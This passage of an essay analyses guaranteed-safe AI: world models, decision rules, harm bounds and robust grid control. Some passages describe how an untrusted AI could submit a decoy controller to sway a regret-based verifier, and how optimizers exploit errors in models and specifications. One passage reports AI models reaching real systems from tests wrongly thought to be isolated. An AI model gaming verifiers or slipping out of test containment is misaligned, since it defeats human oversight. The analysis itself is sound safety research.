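Dalrymple describes the world model in his 2022 draft as infra-Bayesian, but explains in a footnote that he mostly means credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions. Researchers have rediscovered them many times under different names. Dalrymple prefers them because mathematicians have shown that they are the natural way to combine random choices with choices to which nobody can assign a probability. This connects credal sets to existing model-checking algorithms, which a verifier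 can use.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism also tries to account for an agent that is part of the world it models, and it expresses everything desirable as computations that are valuable in themselves. Dalrymple thinks a full solution to alignment will probably need something like it, but he rejects it for a temporary system meant to prevent catastrophe. He expects its policies to fail conservative safety tests because they would pursue consequences without limits on scope and would be aware of their own situation. He also thinks it would probably take more computation than drawing a fixed boundary between the controller and the world. With such a boundary, a grid controller's task doesn't refer to the computer the controller runs on.

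### What a wide set costs

Making the set larger can only strengthen the guarantee, but eventually no controller can satisfy it. If the set contained every distribution that physics doesn't forbid, it would include one in which random thermal motion destroys the transformer under any load. Dalrymple needs sets of probability distributions, not just a list of everything that could happen, because extremely unlikely events stay unlikely within each distribution.

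Less extreme cases require a judgment. Suppose a cyberattack would black out the grid under any plan, and the engineers put its probability somewhere between 0 and 1 in 1,000. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, every plan fails. If they lower the top of the range to 1 in 20,000, the attack no longer rules out any plan. The result still depends on a number the engineers chose, even though they gave a range instead of a single probability. Halpern and Leung make the same complaint about sets of distributions in general, which draw a sharp line between those that count as possible and those that don't.

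*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a small simulation to measure how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%. In a safe world, the arms have no other effect. In a risky world, the 70% arm also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000, so high scores and hidden harm go together, as they do in the transformer example. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in this comparison start with such a probability and choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

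| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. When nearly all the worlds were safe, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian and equal to the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. Whether that is too much depends on the size of the catastrophe, and an operator who fears a national blackout might gladly accept it.

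In another of their tests, an adversary can reset each arm's chance of reward at every step, between 30% and 70% for one arm and between 40% and 80% for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the arm with the 40% minimum, even if the other has rewarded it more often for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice because an adversary could be making the other arm look attractive. The same caution would be a poor response to something that isn't adversarial, such as a run of good weather, so designers have to decide which parts of the world to treat as adversarial.

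### Minimizing regret instead

Maximin has a stranger weakness than excessive caution. It appears when the transformer example includes a third model in which the transformer is new but a solar storm does £50 million of damage whatever the controller does.

| Model | Daily cost of the wind plan | Daily cost of the gas plan |
|---|---|---|
| New transformer | £0.88 million | £0.93 million |
| Old transformer | £5.88 million | £0.93 million |
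| New transformer and solar storm | £50.88 million | £50.93 million |

The storm is now the worst case for both plans, and during the storm the wind plan is £50,000 cheaper. Maximin therefore chooses the wind plan and ignores the old transformer, even though the controller can influence that disaster and can't influence the storm. Letting the uncertainties vary separately would fix this example, because the set would also contain a storm with an old transformer, where the wind plan costs £55.88 million. If the safety specification forbids blackouts and the storm causes one, the robust constraint rejects both plans.

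Minimax regret avoids the problem by comparing each plan with the best available plan in the same model. The gas plan is never more than £50,000 worse than the best choice, whereas the wind plan is £4.95 million worse if the transformer is old. The rule therefore chooses the gas plan, and a storm that adds the same cost to every plan doesn't change that choice.

It is also less cautious. The cupcake robot's greatest possible regret is 10,000 if it continues or goes back, but only 4,999 if it checks, so it checks. Halpern and Leung also give each distribution a weight, which falls as evidence counts against it. Suppose a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. That is less likely if ten are broken than if one is, so the weight on ten falls from 1 to about 0.39. The weighted regret of continuing falls to about 3,900, which is less than that of checking, so the robot continues.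 If the robot only updated each distribution separately, the report would not change its choice, because one distribution would still have exactly one broken cupcake and the other exactly ten. This weighting assumes that a stable process generates the evidence, which is reasonable for the condition of a transformer but not for an attacker who adapts.

Regret depends on which options are available, which is a drawback for guaranteed-safe AI. Halpern and Leung add a gamble that pays 20,000 if one cupcake is broken and −20,000 if ten are. With this option available, checking has a maximum regret of 14,999 and continuing has 10,000, so the robot continues, although it would never choose the gamble itself. When an untrusted AI system proposes the candidate controllers, it could change the outcome by submitting a decoy that passes the verifier. Maximin doesn't have this weakness, because adding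 an option never changes how it ranks the others.

### A search for milder optimization

Neither rule makes the search for a controller less intense, so neither provides the new, milder kind of optimization that the commenter on the 2022 draft expected. The comment uses a standard thought experiment in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate. The task is small but would take very advanced technology. If an unfriendly AI had also planned something harmful, this would show up in some model in the set, and the proof that its policy does only this task would fail.

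Policies that pass might be mild because the models' predictions can differ more for plans with large or unusual effects, and one bad prediction is enough for rejection. Suppose that overloading a transformer for x hours causes damage kx², where k could be anything from 0 to 2, and that the limit on damage is 50. If k were known to be 0.5, a controller could overload the transformer for ten hours, but if it must stay within the limit for every possible value of k, it can do so for only five.

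But a maximizer will use all five. It goes to the edge of the smaller space it has to work in, and verified shields already produce this behavior. The commenter's example would have to show a theorem that only a different kind of optimizer could satisfy. The comment also warns that whatever finds the policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem", because a strong search will find weaknesses that all the world models in the set share.

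A sympathetic reviewer later complained that Dalrymple's plan still lacked prototypes. Aryal and colleagues have since built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles only choices in which the state doesn't change, and they are working on tasks with several steps. The agent shows that worst-case reasoning can run on a computer and protect an agent from a trap. However, it maximizes its guaranteed reward, so it doesn't provide the commenter's example.

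### Letting evidence narrow the set

Credal sets treat every member alike, however badly it has predicted the data. Bayesian methods can drop theories that predict badly and still take the worst case over the rest. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proves bounds of this kind for a list of theories, each with a prior probability, assuming that the true theory, i*, is on the list.

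The proof relies on the fact that the truth rarely looks very implausible. Let P(i*) be the prior probability of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior probability never falls below δ·P(i*), however long the data keep coming. Two bounds on harm follow:

- Choose a threshold α below δ·P(i*), and discard only theories whose posterior is below α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always remains, so the real probability of harm is at most the highest that any remaining theory predicts.
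- Without discarding anything, multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, take the largest result, and divide it by δ·P(i*). With the same confidence, the real probability of harm is no higher than this.

Suppose the transformer really is old, the engineers gave that theory a prior of 10%, and δ is 5%. With probability at least 95%, the theory's posterior never falls below 0.5%. If α is 0.4%, the theory stays in the set and the ten bad plans fail.

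The bound that discards nothing is much looser. If the old-transformer theory has a posterior of 2% and predicts certain failure, the bound is 0.02/0.005, or 4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The posterior would have to fall below 1 in 2 million for the bound on the risk to fall below 1 in 10,000.

Both bounds hold at every step, so a guardrail could apply them to each decision during operation. Evidence can also remove a needlessly pessimistic theory, which a fixed credal set doesn't allow. But choosing α requires some idea of the prior probability of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. If the engineers had given the old transformer a prior of one in a million, α would have to be below one in 20 million. At that threshold, many far-fetched theories would also remain, and some of them would probably predict disaster for every plan.

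## Does maximizing find the errors that the proof leaves out?

A wider set of world models leaves fewer hazards outside the proof, but nobody can show that none remain. Whether a verified controller should also stop short of maximizing depends on how likely its search is to run into the remaining hazards. If a maximizer is no more likely to do so than a human operator, stopping short costs money for little benefit. But if pursuing a high score leads the controller towards those hazards, a valid proof may give people confidence in the wrong controller.

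### Four conditions that make maximizing safe

Soundness means that whatever the verifier accepts is safe once deployed. It follows from four conditions. Let π be the deployed controller and p the highest acceptable violation probability.

1. *Coverage:* along every course of events that π can cause, the real probabilities of what happens next belong to the set that the world model allows.
2. *Meaning:* every course of events that satisfies the safety specification is one that people would accept as safe.
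3. *Correct verification:* the verifier accepts π only if its violation probability is at most p under every distribution that the model allows.
4. *Identity:* the system that runs in the world is the one that the verifier examined.

When all four hold, the real probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p. By identity, π is the controller that acts. By coverage, one of the distributions in the model describes what really happens when π acts. By correct verification, π breaks the specification with probability at most p under that distribution. By meaning, every unsafe outcome breaks the specification, so unsafe outcomes can't be more likely than violations.

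The proof doesn't depend on how π was found. The same bound holds whether π came from a random draw, a human engineer or a hostile superintelligence maximizing as hard as it can.

Coverage does depend on π, however, and developers have to establish it before they know which controller the search will return, so they need it for every controller that could pass. If coverage fails for one passing controller in a thousand, the theorem's guarantee still applies to the other 999, but the likelihood of deploying the one where it fails depends on how developers choose among them.

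Real systems have broken all four conditions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites a robotaxi that broke coverage when it failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath its chassis and drove on, dragging the person along. Coverage also failed in 2026 when AI models reached real systems from tests that developers wrongly believed were isolated (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026). The one-legged robot in Carey's experiments broke the second condition because it leaned forward, as its reward required, until it fell over. Defects in proof-checking software have sometimes let AI provers succeed with invalid proofs. Attackers have broken identity by exploiting physical properties of the hardware to get into formally verified systems, as Dalrymple and colleagues note.

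The robotaxi encountered a gap in its model by accident, as any controller might, without searching for one. Maximizing adds to that risk only if the search leads to such gaps more often than ordinary operation does.

### Errors along the chosen controller's path

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a model that is only probably right. Their bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, discussed earlier with deadlines, is about 90% when the error probability ε is at most 0.0001 per step and the controller runs for 1,000 steps.

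The derivation shows what ε has to mean. Let eₜ(π) be the probability that the model is wrong at step t, given that π is in control and the model has been right until then. The probability that the model is right throughout is

(1 − e₁(π)) × (1 − e₂(π)) × … × (1 − eₙ(π)),

which is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ if no eₜ(π) exceeds ε. The steps don't have to be independent. But suppose engineers know only the overall probability of an error at each step, without the condition that the model has been right so far. Then they can rely only on 1 − nε. Over 1,000 steps the two figures are nearly the same, 90.5% and 90.0%. Over a year of hourly steps they are 42% and 12%.

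The more serious restriction is that every eₜ depends on π, so the limit ε must hold in the situations that the chosen controller reaches. But engineers usually measure the model's average error on records of past operation by other controllers or people.

In the example of 10,000 dispatch plans, the model is wrong about ten, or 0.1%. An engineer who tested it on plans drawn at random would estimate its error at 0.001 per plan and expect a verified plan to be safe 99.9% of the time. That average is correct for random plans, but the maximizer always picks one of the ten. For that plan the probability of error is 1, so the bound is 0.

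The same thing can happen hour by hour. Suppose the model is wrong in a kind of situation that made up one hour in 10,000 under human operators.

| How often the controller enters that situation, compared with the operators | Model error per hour | Guaranteed safety over 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As often | 0.0001 | 90% |
| 10 times as often | 0.001 | 37% |
| 100 times as often | 0.01 | 0.004% |

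These are lower bounds, because the calculation treats every error as a disaster and many would be harmless. Still, a controller that steers toward the situation can make a useful guarantee worthless, even if the model stays the same. A quantilizer that samples a whole plan from past practice multiplies the expected number of hours in that situation by at most 1/q, whereas a maximizer has no such limit.

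Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse delivery agent that trains mostly in the main corridor, then identifies a rarely visited shortcut as the better route. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the agent has never encountered the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the route as uncertified until there are enough data about it. A maximizer could still choose the best certified route, so this is a way to keep ε small without giving up maximization. It works only if the verifier detects that the shortcut is unfamiliar. In the dispatch example, heavy loading might look familiar if operators had often loaded the transformer heavily when it was new.

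Deployment can also make a tested model out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people might drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, so a failure rate measured over a million miles might no longer hold. They advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. No controller avoids this entirely, but one that changes its surroundings less gives people less reason to react.

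### Controllers trained inside learned simulators

Researchers have seen optimizers find errors in world models many times, mostly in reinforcement learning. To save time and avoid accidents, developers often train a controller in a simulator that is itself a neural network trained on data. When the controller learns to take advantage of the simulator's mistakes, they call it *model exploitation*.

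Ha and Schmidhuber gave a well-known early example in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). Their networks learned from recorded play how the video game *Doom* looks and changes from moment to moment. They then trained a very small controller entirely inside this learned game, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". A policy of this kind gets a perfect score of 2,100 most of the time in the simulation, yet does worse than random play in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong.

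Selection for a high score was enough to find the simulator's error, even though the controller had no hostile aims and was given no information that the simulator differed from the game. A verifier that checked the controller against the same simulator would have had the same error and overestimated how safe the controller was from fireballs.

The gap was also obvious, so people may be able to spot such errors and fix them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested a way to find and correct errors on simulated mazes. Their models had each learned from only 500 recorded moves and predicted between 84% and 88% of moves correctly. The method finds situations where several copies of the model disagree, generates pairs of imagined runs from there, and collects judgments of which run in each pair is more realistic. After 1,600 comparisons, accuracy was between 94% and 97%, depending on the size of the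 maze.

The wording of the question affects which run people choose. In one of their examples, an imagined run reaches the goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. Someone asked which run is more realistic would reject it, but someone asked which is better at the task might choose it for its speed, and so teach the system to exploit the error. Performance reviews of a grid controller could go wrong in the same way if reviewers saw only the simulated savings and rewarded them.

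Accuracy of 97% is a large improvement for most purposes, but the figure covers all moves in the maze. If the model wrongly treats even one wall as passable, a planner searching for the shortest route may choose a path through it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured how well the repaired models predicted moves, but not whether a planner could still exploit their errors.

However, maximizing against an imperfect model needn't go wrong when the model is good and the planning horizon is short. The controller in *Dream-MPC* (2026) optimizes its actions directly against a learned model, which ought to invite exploitation of the model's errors. But on a task called Acrobot Swingup, its reward almost exactly matched the model's prediction in ten test episodes for each of three training runs. This is probably because the controller looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so new observations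 correct its predictions before errors can build up. This was one simulated task, and *Dream-MPC* cautions that models of other tasks may be less accurate.

### When more optimization lowers the true reward

Like the world model, the specification can contain errors. Developers often replace a concept that is hard to define, such as harm, with a proxy that is easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in normal conditions may fail once it becomes "an optimisation target". They conclude that a safety specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable when the system it governs is good at optimizing or planning.

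Wherever safety costs money, a controller that maximizes savings is pushed toward harms that the safety proxy misses, because allowing them is cheaper than preventing them. This is true even though the controller can satisfy the proxy completely and isn't optimizing its score on it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy too much lowers the true reward. They built thousands of small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each, they drew a true reward at random and made proxies by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions. They trained controllers on each proxy with steadily increasing intensity and recorded the true reward at every stage. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases.

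In the other 80.7%, maximizing the wrong reward did no worse than stopping earlier. The worlds were small and the rewards random, so neither figure is a forecast for a power grid, but the geometric explanation for the fall does carry over.

Each controller corresponds to a point that records how often it takes each action in each state. These points fill a shape with flat faces, and each reward rises steadily in a fixed direction across it. If the proxy's direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, training improves both at first. When training reaches a face and can't continue straight, it follows the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. That direction may lead away from the true reward, in which case every further gain on the proxy lowers the true reward.

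A safety limit, such as a cap on the probability of a blackout, removes some controllers and can add another face to the shape. A maximizer that reaches the cap then moves along it to save more. Verified shields leave optimizers at the safety limit, which may be where this reversal begins.

Karwowski and colleagues used the geometry to derive a rule for when to stop training. Developers first choose θ, the largest angle they think could separate the proxy from the true reward. A training step lowers the true reward if the angle between the two is more than 90°, so training should stop once its direction differs from the proxy's by more than 90° − θ. If θ is 30°, training stops at 60°, where the proxy is rising at half its fastest possible rate.

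In their experiments, the rule prevented the fall in every case. It also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ might fall, although most of these rewards would have kept rising.

Unlike a fixed performance bar, such as £950,000 a day, this rule sets a stopping point that depends on whether the search has begun to turn away from what people want. But the rule only works if θ is large enough. Developers can estimate this angle by having experts judge the true reward in a sample of cases, though the experts can't account for a hazard none of them has thought of.

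Later theory extends these results from wrong rewards to wrong world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of controllers in the opposite order from reality. Its central theorem covers any set of controllers that designers can vary continuously. If the model and reality disagree anywhere in the ranking, and neither rates all the controllers as equal, then the model ranks some pair in the wrong order. Its errors therefore can't be limited to treating unequal controllers as equal. The same is true if designers consider only controllers that come close to the best, so requiring high performance doesn't avoid the problem.

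A reversal might be too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a limit on its size. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let d be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any event in the next step, over all situations and actions. Let g be the largest reversal that designers will tolerate. No reversal exceeds g as long as the controller's effective planning horizon is at most

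H = ½ [1 + g + √((1 − g)² + 4g/d)].

With d at 0.0001 and g at 1, the safe horizon is 101 steps. If the controller plans over 1,000 steps, the model may rate one controller up to 91 units of reward above another that is actually better by the same amount, out of a possible total of 1,000. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore makes the possible reversal about ninety times as large. This fits the good result in *Dream-MPC*, and Karwowski and colleagues likewise found that a proxy did less damage when controllers looked less far ahead.

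Here too the relevant error is the largest one anywhere, not the average, so developers who report that a model is right 99.99% of the time on test data haven't shown that d is 0.0001.

For guaranteed-safe AI, the theorem is less damaging than its title suggests. It concerns rankings, and a verifier can rank controllers wrongly as long as the real violation probability never exceeds the model's figure. A model that exaggerates some dangers more than others will put safe controllers in the wrong order, which may cost its owners money, but it won't lead the verifier to approve an unsafe one. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for models that err in this direction where feasible. The Doom simulator, the mazes and the Acrobot model were all attempts to predict outcomes as accurately as possible, with no safety margin. They are strong evidence against giving an optimizer a learned simulator and trusting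 the result. The evidence is weaker against a model that engineers have deliberately made pessimistic, though such a model can still omit a hazard altogether.

### Cheap proofs and weak specifications

AI has made it much easier to write software and to search for proofs about it. According to Ammann, AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a human team used to produce in months. In her 2026 thesis, she predicts that as proof search grows, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She expects valid proofs of the wrong statement to be a bigger problem than a shortage of proofs.

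Suppose, for example, that a developer asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. The developer can add that the output must contain exactly the same items as the input, but the specification would still not limit how long the program takes or forbid it from sending a copy of the list to somebody else.

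Satisficing doesn't reliably help here. The useless program is one of the shortest and easiest to verify, so a satisficer that accepted the first program with a valid proof might well return it. A random draw from the programs that human programmers tend to write would protect the developer better, because few programmers asked to sort a list would write a program that returns an empty one.

Realistic specifications have less obvious gaps. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is translating programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same as the C program and to be free of listed classes of security weakness. The world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that specifications for this task can be partial, and that "the same" is hard to define when the two programs have very different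 structures. The proof can be perfect even if the Rust program has a kind of weakness that nobody listed or faces an attacker with an ability that nobody considered.

However, a good specification can withstand a determined search for gaps. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which used formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, a small program at the core of an operating system. Expert attackers spent a long time attacking real systems with these components, including a manned helicopter, and the components held up. The attackers were optimizers of a kind, since they were looking for anything the proofs had left out. This is probably the best practical support for using a free optimizer behind a proof. But it comes from software, where people have designed the environment and can describe it exactly.

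Ammann wants tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Some of that work will involve using AI to search for behavior that satisfies the specification but that people would reject. A strong optimizer is useful for this before deployment, when the flaws it finds can't yet cause serious harm.

### The dispute over adequate world models

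Critics doubt that anyone can satisfy the coverage condition outside software. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program-testing tool, argues this in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He sees a substantial gap at each step from the properties people want to the specification, then to the implementation, and then to reality. In his view, guaranteed-safe AI has not solved the problem but "moved it around a bit", since someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers studied threats directly.

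Other critics cite examples from engineering. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but their result covered only the program, not the descent through the atmosphere. Self-driving cars rely on noisy sensors and neural networks to interpret their data, and no manufacturer sells one with a proof that it won't crash. A model may also need measurements nobody can obtain, such as the detailed state of a human body.

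Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers these objections by arguing that a safety guarantee needs a model whose claims are true, but not necessarily exact. A model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature or having complete data about the starting conditions. One critic thought the approach promised a failure rate of zero, and Martinez Suñe replies that a safety specification can refer to probabilities of harm.

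Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. An approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that this approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot's success is evidence that a simple model can support good performance, but it doesn't show that such a model covers everything that could go wrong, which a safety proof requires.

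The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had earlier proposed that machines which synthesize DNA should have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of human genetic material does. Ammann proposes an easier test, which checks whether any protein that a virus codes for can help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people. Because the model is conservative, the test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro suggests an even simpler safeguard, a machine that makes only the sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

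Both proposals replace a prediction that nobody can make with a narrower rule that a machine can check. This is a sensible way to get coverage, but it makes safety depend more on the meaning condition. A sequence that doesn't help a virus into a cell might still code for a toxin, and the board might approve something harmful. An approved list also leaves little room for optimization, so a designer who relies on one has in practice accepted a strong form of restraint.

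Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if a system can do that, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough. But a model good enough to find one course of action that works may not be good enough to exclude harm along every course of events that the controller might cause. A system could model a grid well enough to run it profitably without modeling the damage it was doing to a transformer. The model might also exist only inside a neural network, in a form that no verifier can use.

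They also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because people can examine and correct explicit assumptions, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true. Designers who add a quantilizer to a verifier depend less on the world model's assumptions, because the quantilizer relies on the record of ordinary practice instead.

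Human behavior is a particular difficulty because no one has an accurate model of it that others can inspect. A verifier can treat it as Knightian uncertainty and check a set of possible behaviors, but somebody has to define the set. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anybody would produce a conservative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Engineers may need only a range for demand and a list of possible operator mistakes to define the set for a grid, but the set for a chatbot would have to include every way people might respond to what they read.

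Ammann largely concedes this point. She thinks the approach is best suited to domains that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and doesn't think it promising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape, replied that he still found the advocacy frustrating. He wrote that advocates have closed, well-understood domains in mind when they discuss feasibility, but mean advanced AI in general when they argue for the approach's importance. The complaint is fair about general-purpose AI but less so about a grid controller. Even a grid, though, includes ageing equipment, attackers and millions of customers, which engineers understand less well than power flow.

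Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring during operation but calls it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Monitoring is compatible with a guarantee, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor tests one of its conditions. If sensor readings depart from what the model allows, coverage has failed and the backup controller can take over. Monitoring therefore protects a maximizer against some of the errors that its search may find, but only those that show up in the readings before the damage is done. Insulation that deteriorates gradually inside a transformer may not affect the voltage or the power flow until the day it fails, and detecting it earlier would require a sensor for a problem that nobody had thought to put in the model.

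## How control engineering limits an optimizer under uncertainty

For decades, engineers have let optimizers run refineries, vehicles and power grids using models they knew were inaccurate. They usually estimate how far the real system might depart from the model, tighten the controller's limits by that amount, and let it maximize within what remains. They seldom make the controller pursue its objective less hard. This is probably the longest test of optimizers that maximize freely within safety limits, although the optimizers have been fairly weak.

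### Planning again at every step

Much of this work uses model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller repeats a short cycle:

1. Measure the current state of the system.
2. Use the model to find the cheapest sequence of actions over a short horizon, such as the next six hours, that respects every limit.
3. Carry out only the first action.
4. Measure again and make a new plan.

The controller in *Dream-MPC* replans repeatedly, which keeps its prediction errors from building up. Engineers also usually require every plan to end in a state from which the controller can stay within the limits.

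Replanning doesn't protect a limit if the plan leaves no margin. Suppose a battery must always hold at least 20 megawatt-hours (MWh) in reserve. Selling stored power earns money, so the most profitable plan often runs the battery down to exactly 20. If demand in that hour exceeds the forecast by 3 MWh, the battery falls to 17 before the controller can replan.

### Tubes around the plan

Robust MPC starts from a bound on the disturbance. If demand never exceeds the hourly forecast by more than 3 MWh, the controller can plan to have at least 23 MWh left in the battery after the first hour. But over six hours the errors could add up to 18 MWh, and a margin that large would make the battery almost useless.

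Engineers therefore add a simple feedback rule that pushes the real system back towards the plan whenever the two differ. This keeps the real state inside a *tube* around the planned one, and the planner works with limits tightened by the tube's width. *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (2021) explains that the feedback makes the method much less conservative by keeping the tube narrow.

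*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies this to a two-wheeled robot that balances like an upside-down pendulum. The disturbance can change the input voltage by up to 0.075 volts. If δ₁ is the margin needed one step ahead, the later margins follow the rule

δᵢ₊₁ = 0.815 δᵢ + δ₁.

The factor of 0.815 means that the feedback removes 18.5% of the existing error at each step, while a new disturbance may add up to δ₁. The margin is 1.8δ₁ after two steps and 4.7δ₁ after ten, and it never exceeds 5.4δ₁. If the feedback removed none of the error, the margin would be 10δ₁ after ten steps and would keep growing.

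*System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) describes another common version, which applies the widest margin from the first step onward. Wide margins reduce the number of starting states a controller can handle, since some have no plan that fits inside the tightened limits. *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening* (2022) computes the smallest sufficient margins in advance so that the controller can work from more starting states.

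As long as the disturbance stays within its bound, the real system stays within its limits, however hard the planner optimizes and even if an adversary chooses each disturbance. If the bound is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, which is the coverage problem again.

### How wide a margin a power line needs

Some disturbances have no useful upper bound. The wind occasionally drops much further than anyone forecast, and a grid that prepared for the worst imaginable drop would be very expensive to run. In such cases, engineers use a chance constraint, which allows the system to exceed a limit with a small probability.

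In *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett (2012) simulated the grid of the US Pacific Northwest with wind supplying 9% of the power. Standard dispatch software treats the wind forecast as exact, and its cheapest schedule put eight lines at significant risk of overload, two of them with a probability of about 50%. A line scheduled to run exactly at its limit would have about that probability of overload, because the forecast error is about equally likely to push the flow above the limit or below it. When the software instead limited each line's probability of overload to 1%, none of the eight lines remained at significant risk. The method is fast enough for routine use, since a typical case on a model of the Polish grid with 2,746 nodes took 20 seconds on a laptop.

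The calculation for a single line is short. Suppose a line can carry 100 megawatts (MW), the forecast errors in its flow average zero with a standard deviation of 2 MW, and operators will accept an overload 1% of the time. Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues (2015), in *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints*, turn the chance constraint into an ordinary limit on the planned flow:

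planned flow ≤ 100 − 2k.

The multiplier k depends on the permitted probability ε and on what engineers assume about the errors. For normally distributed errors and an ε of 1%, k is 2.33, so the margin is about 4.7 MW. If engineers know only the mean and the variance, they can use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality (Cantelli's inequality), which gives k = √((1 − ε)/ε) = √99 ≈ 9.95 and a margin of 19.9 MW. Roald and colleagues' formulas also cover assumptions between these two.

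| What engineers assume about the errors | Margin if ε is 1% | Margin if ε is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.7 MW | 7.4 MW |
| Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails | 5.3 MW | 18.4 MW |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 9.4 MW | 94.3 MW |
| Single peak | 13.2 MW | 133.3 MW |
| Only the mean and variance | 19.9 MW | 200.0 MW |

Engineers who wrongly assume a normal distribution may take much more risk than they intended. With a margin of 4.7 MW, the line would overload about 16% of the time under some distributions with the same mean and variance.

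The right-hand column matters more for guaranteed-safe AI, which aims at very small probabilities of harm. At 1 in 10,000, the last two margins exceed the line's capacity, so no planned flow satisfies the constraint. Whether the margin should be 7 MW or 200 MW depends entirely on how often extreme errors occur, and ordinary records contain few of them.

Roald and colleagues tested the five assumptions on a standard 118-node test grid, using real forecast errors from Austria and an allowed violation probability of 10%. Dispatch that ignored the errors broke some limits 80% of the time. With the normal assumption, lines and generators at their tightened limits broke their actual limits just under 10% of the time on average, and almost 11% in the worst case. The average fell to 3% with the single-peak assumption and to 0.25% when the method used only the mean and covariance, which produced the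 safest and most expensive schedule.

Statistical tests showed that the errors were probably not normal, yet the normal margin was close to the one the data required. Roald and colleagues recommend the normal margin when the permitted probability is a guideline, and the single-peak assumption when it is a strict limit. Engineers would therefore have to accept the higher cost for a safety specification with a strict limit.

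Each of these margins protects only one line. If 100 lines each had an independent 1% chance of overload, at least one would be overloaded 63% of the time. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that any line is overloaded. In *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy*, Brock, Zhang and colleagues (2025) enforce such a constraint with distributionally robust optimization, which protects against a set of distributions near the recorded data, similar to a credal set. They prove that no other approach with the same guarantee is more efficient. *MDR-DeePC* (2025) applies the same idea to predictive control by minimizing the expected cost under the worst combination of unknown parameters and noise distribution.

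### What optimizing costs in samples

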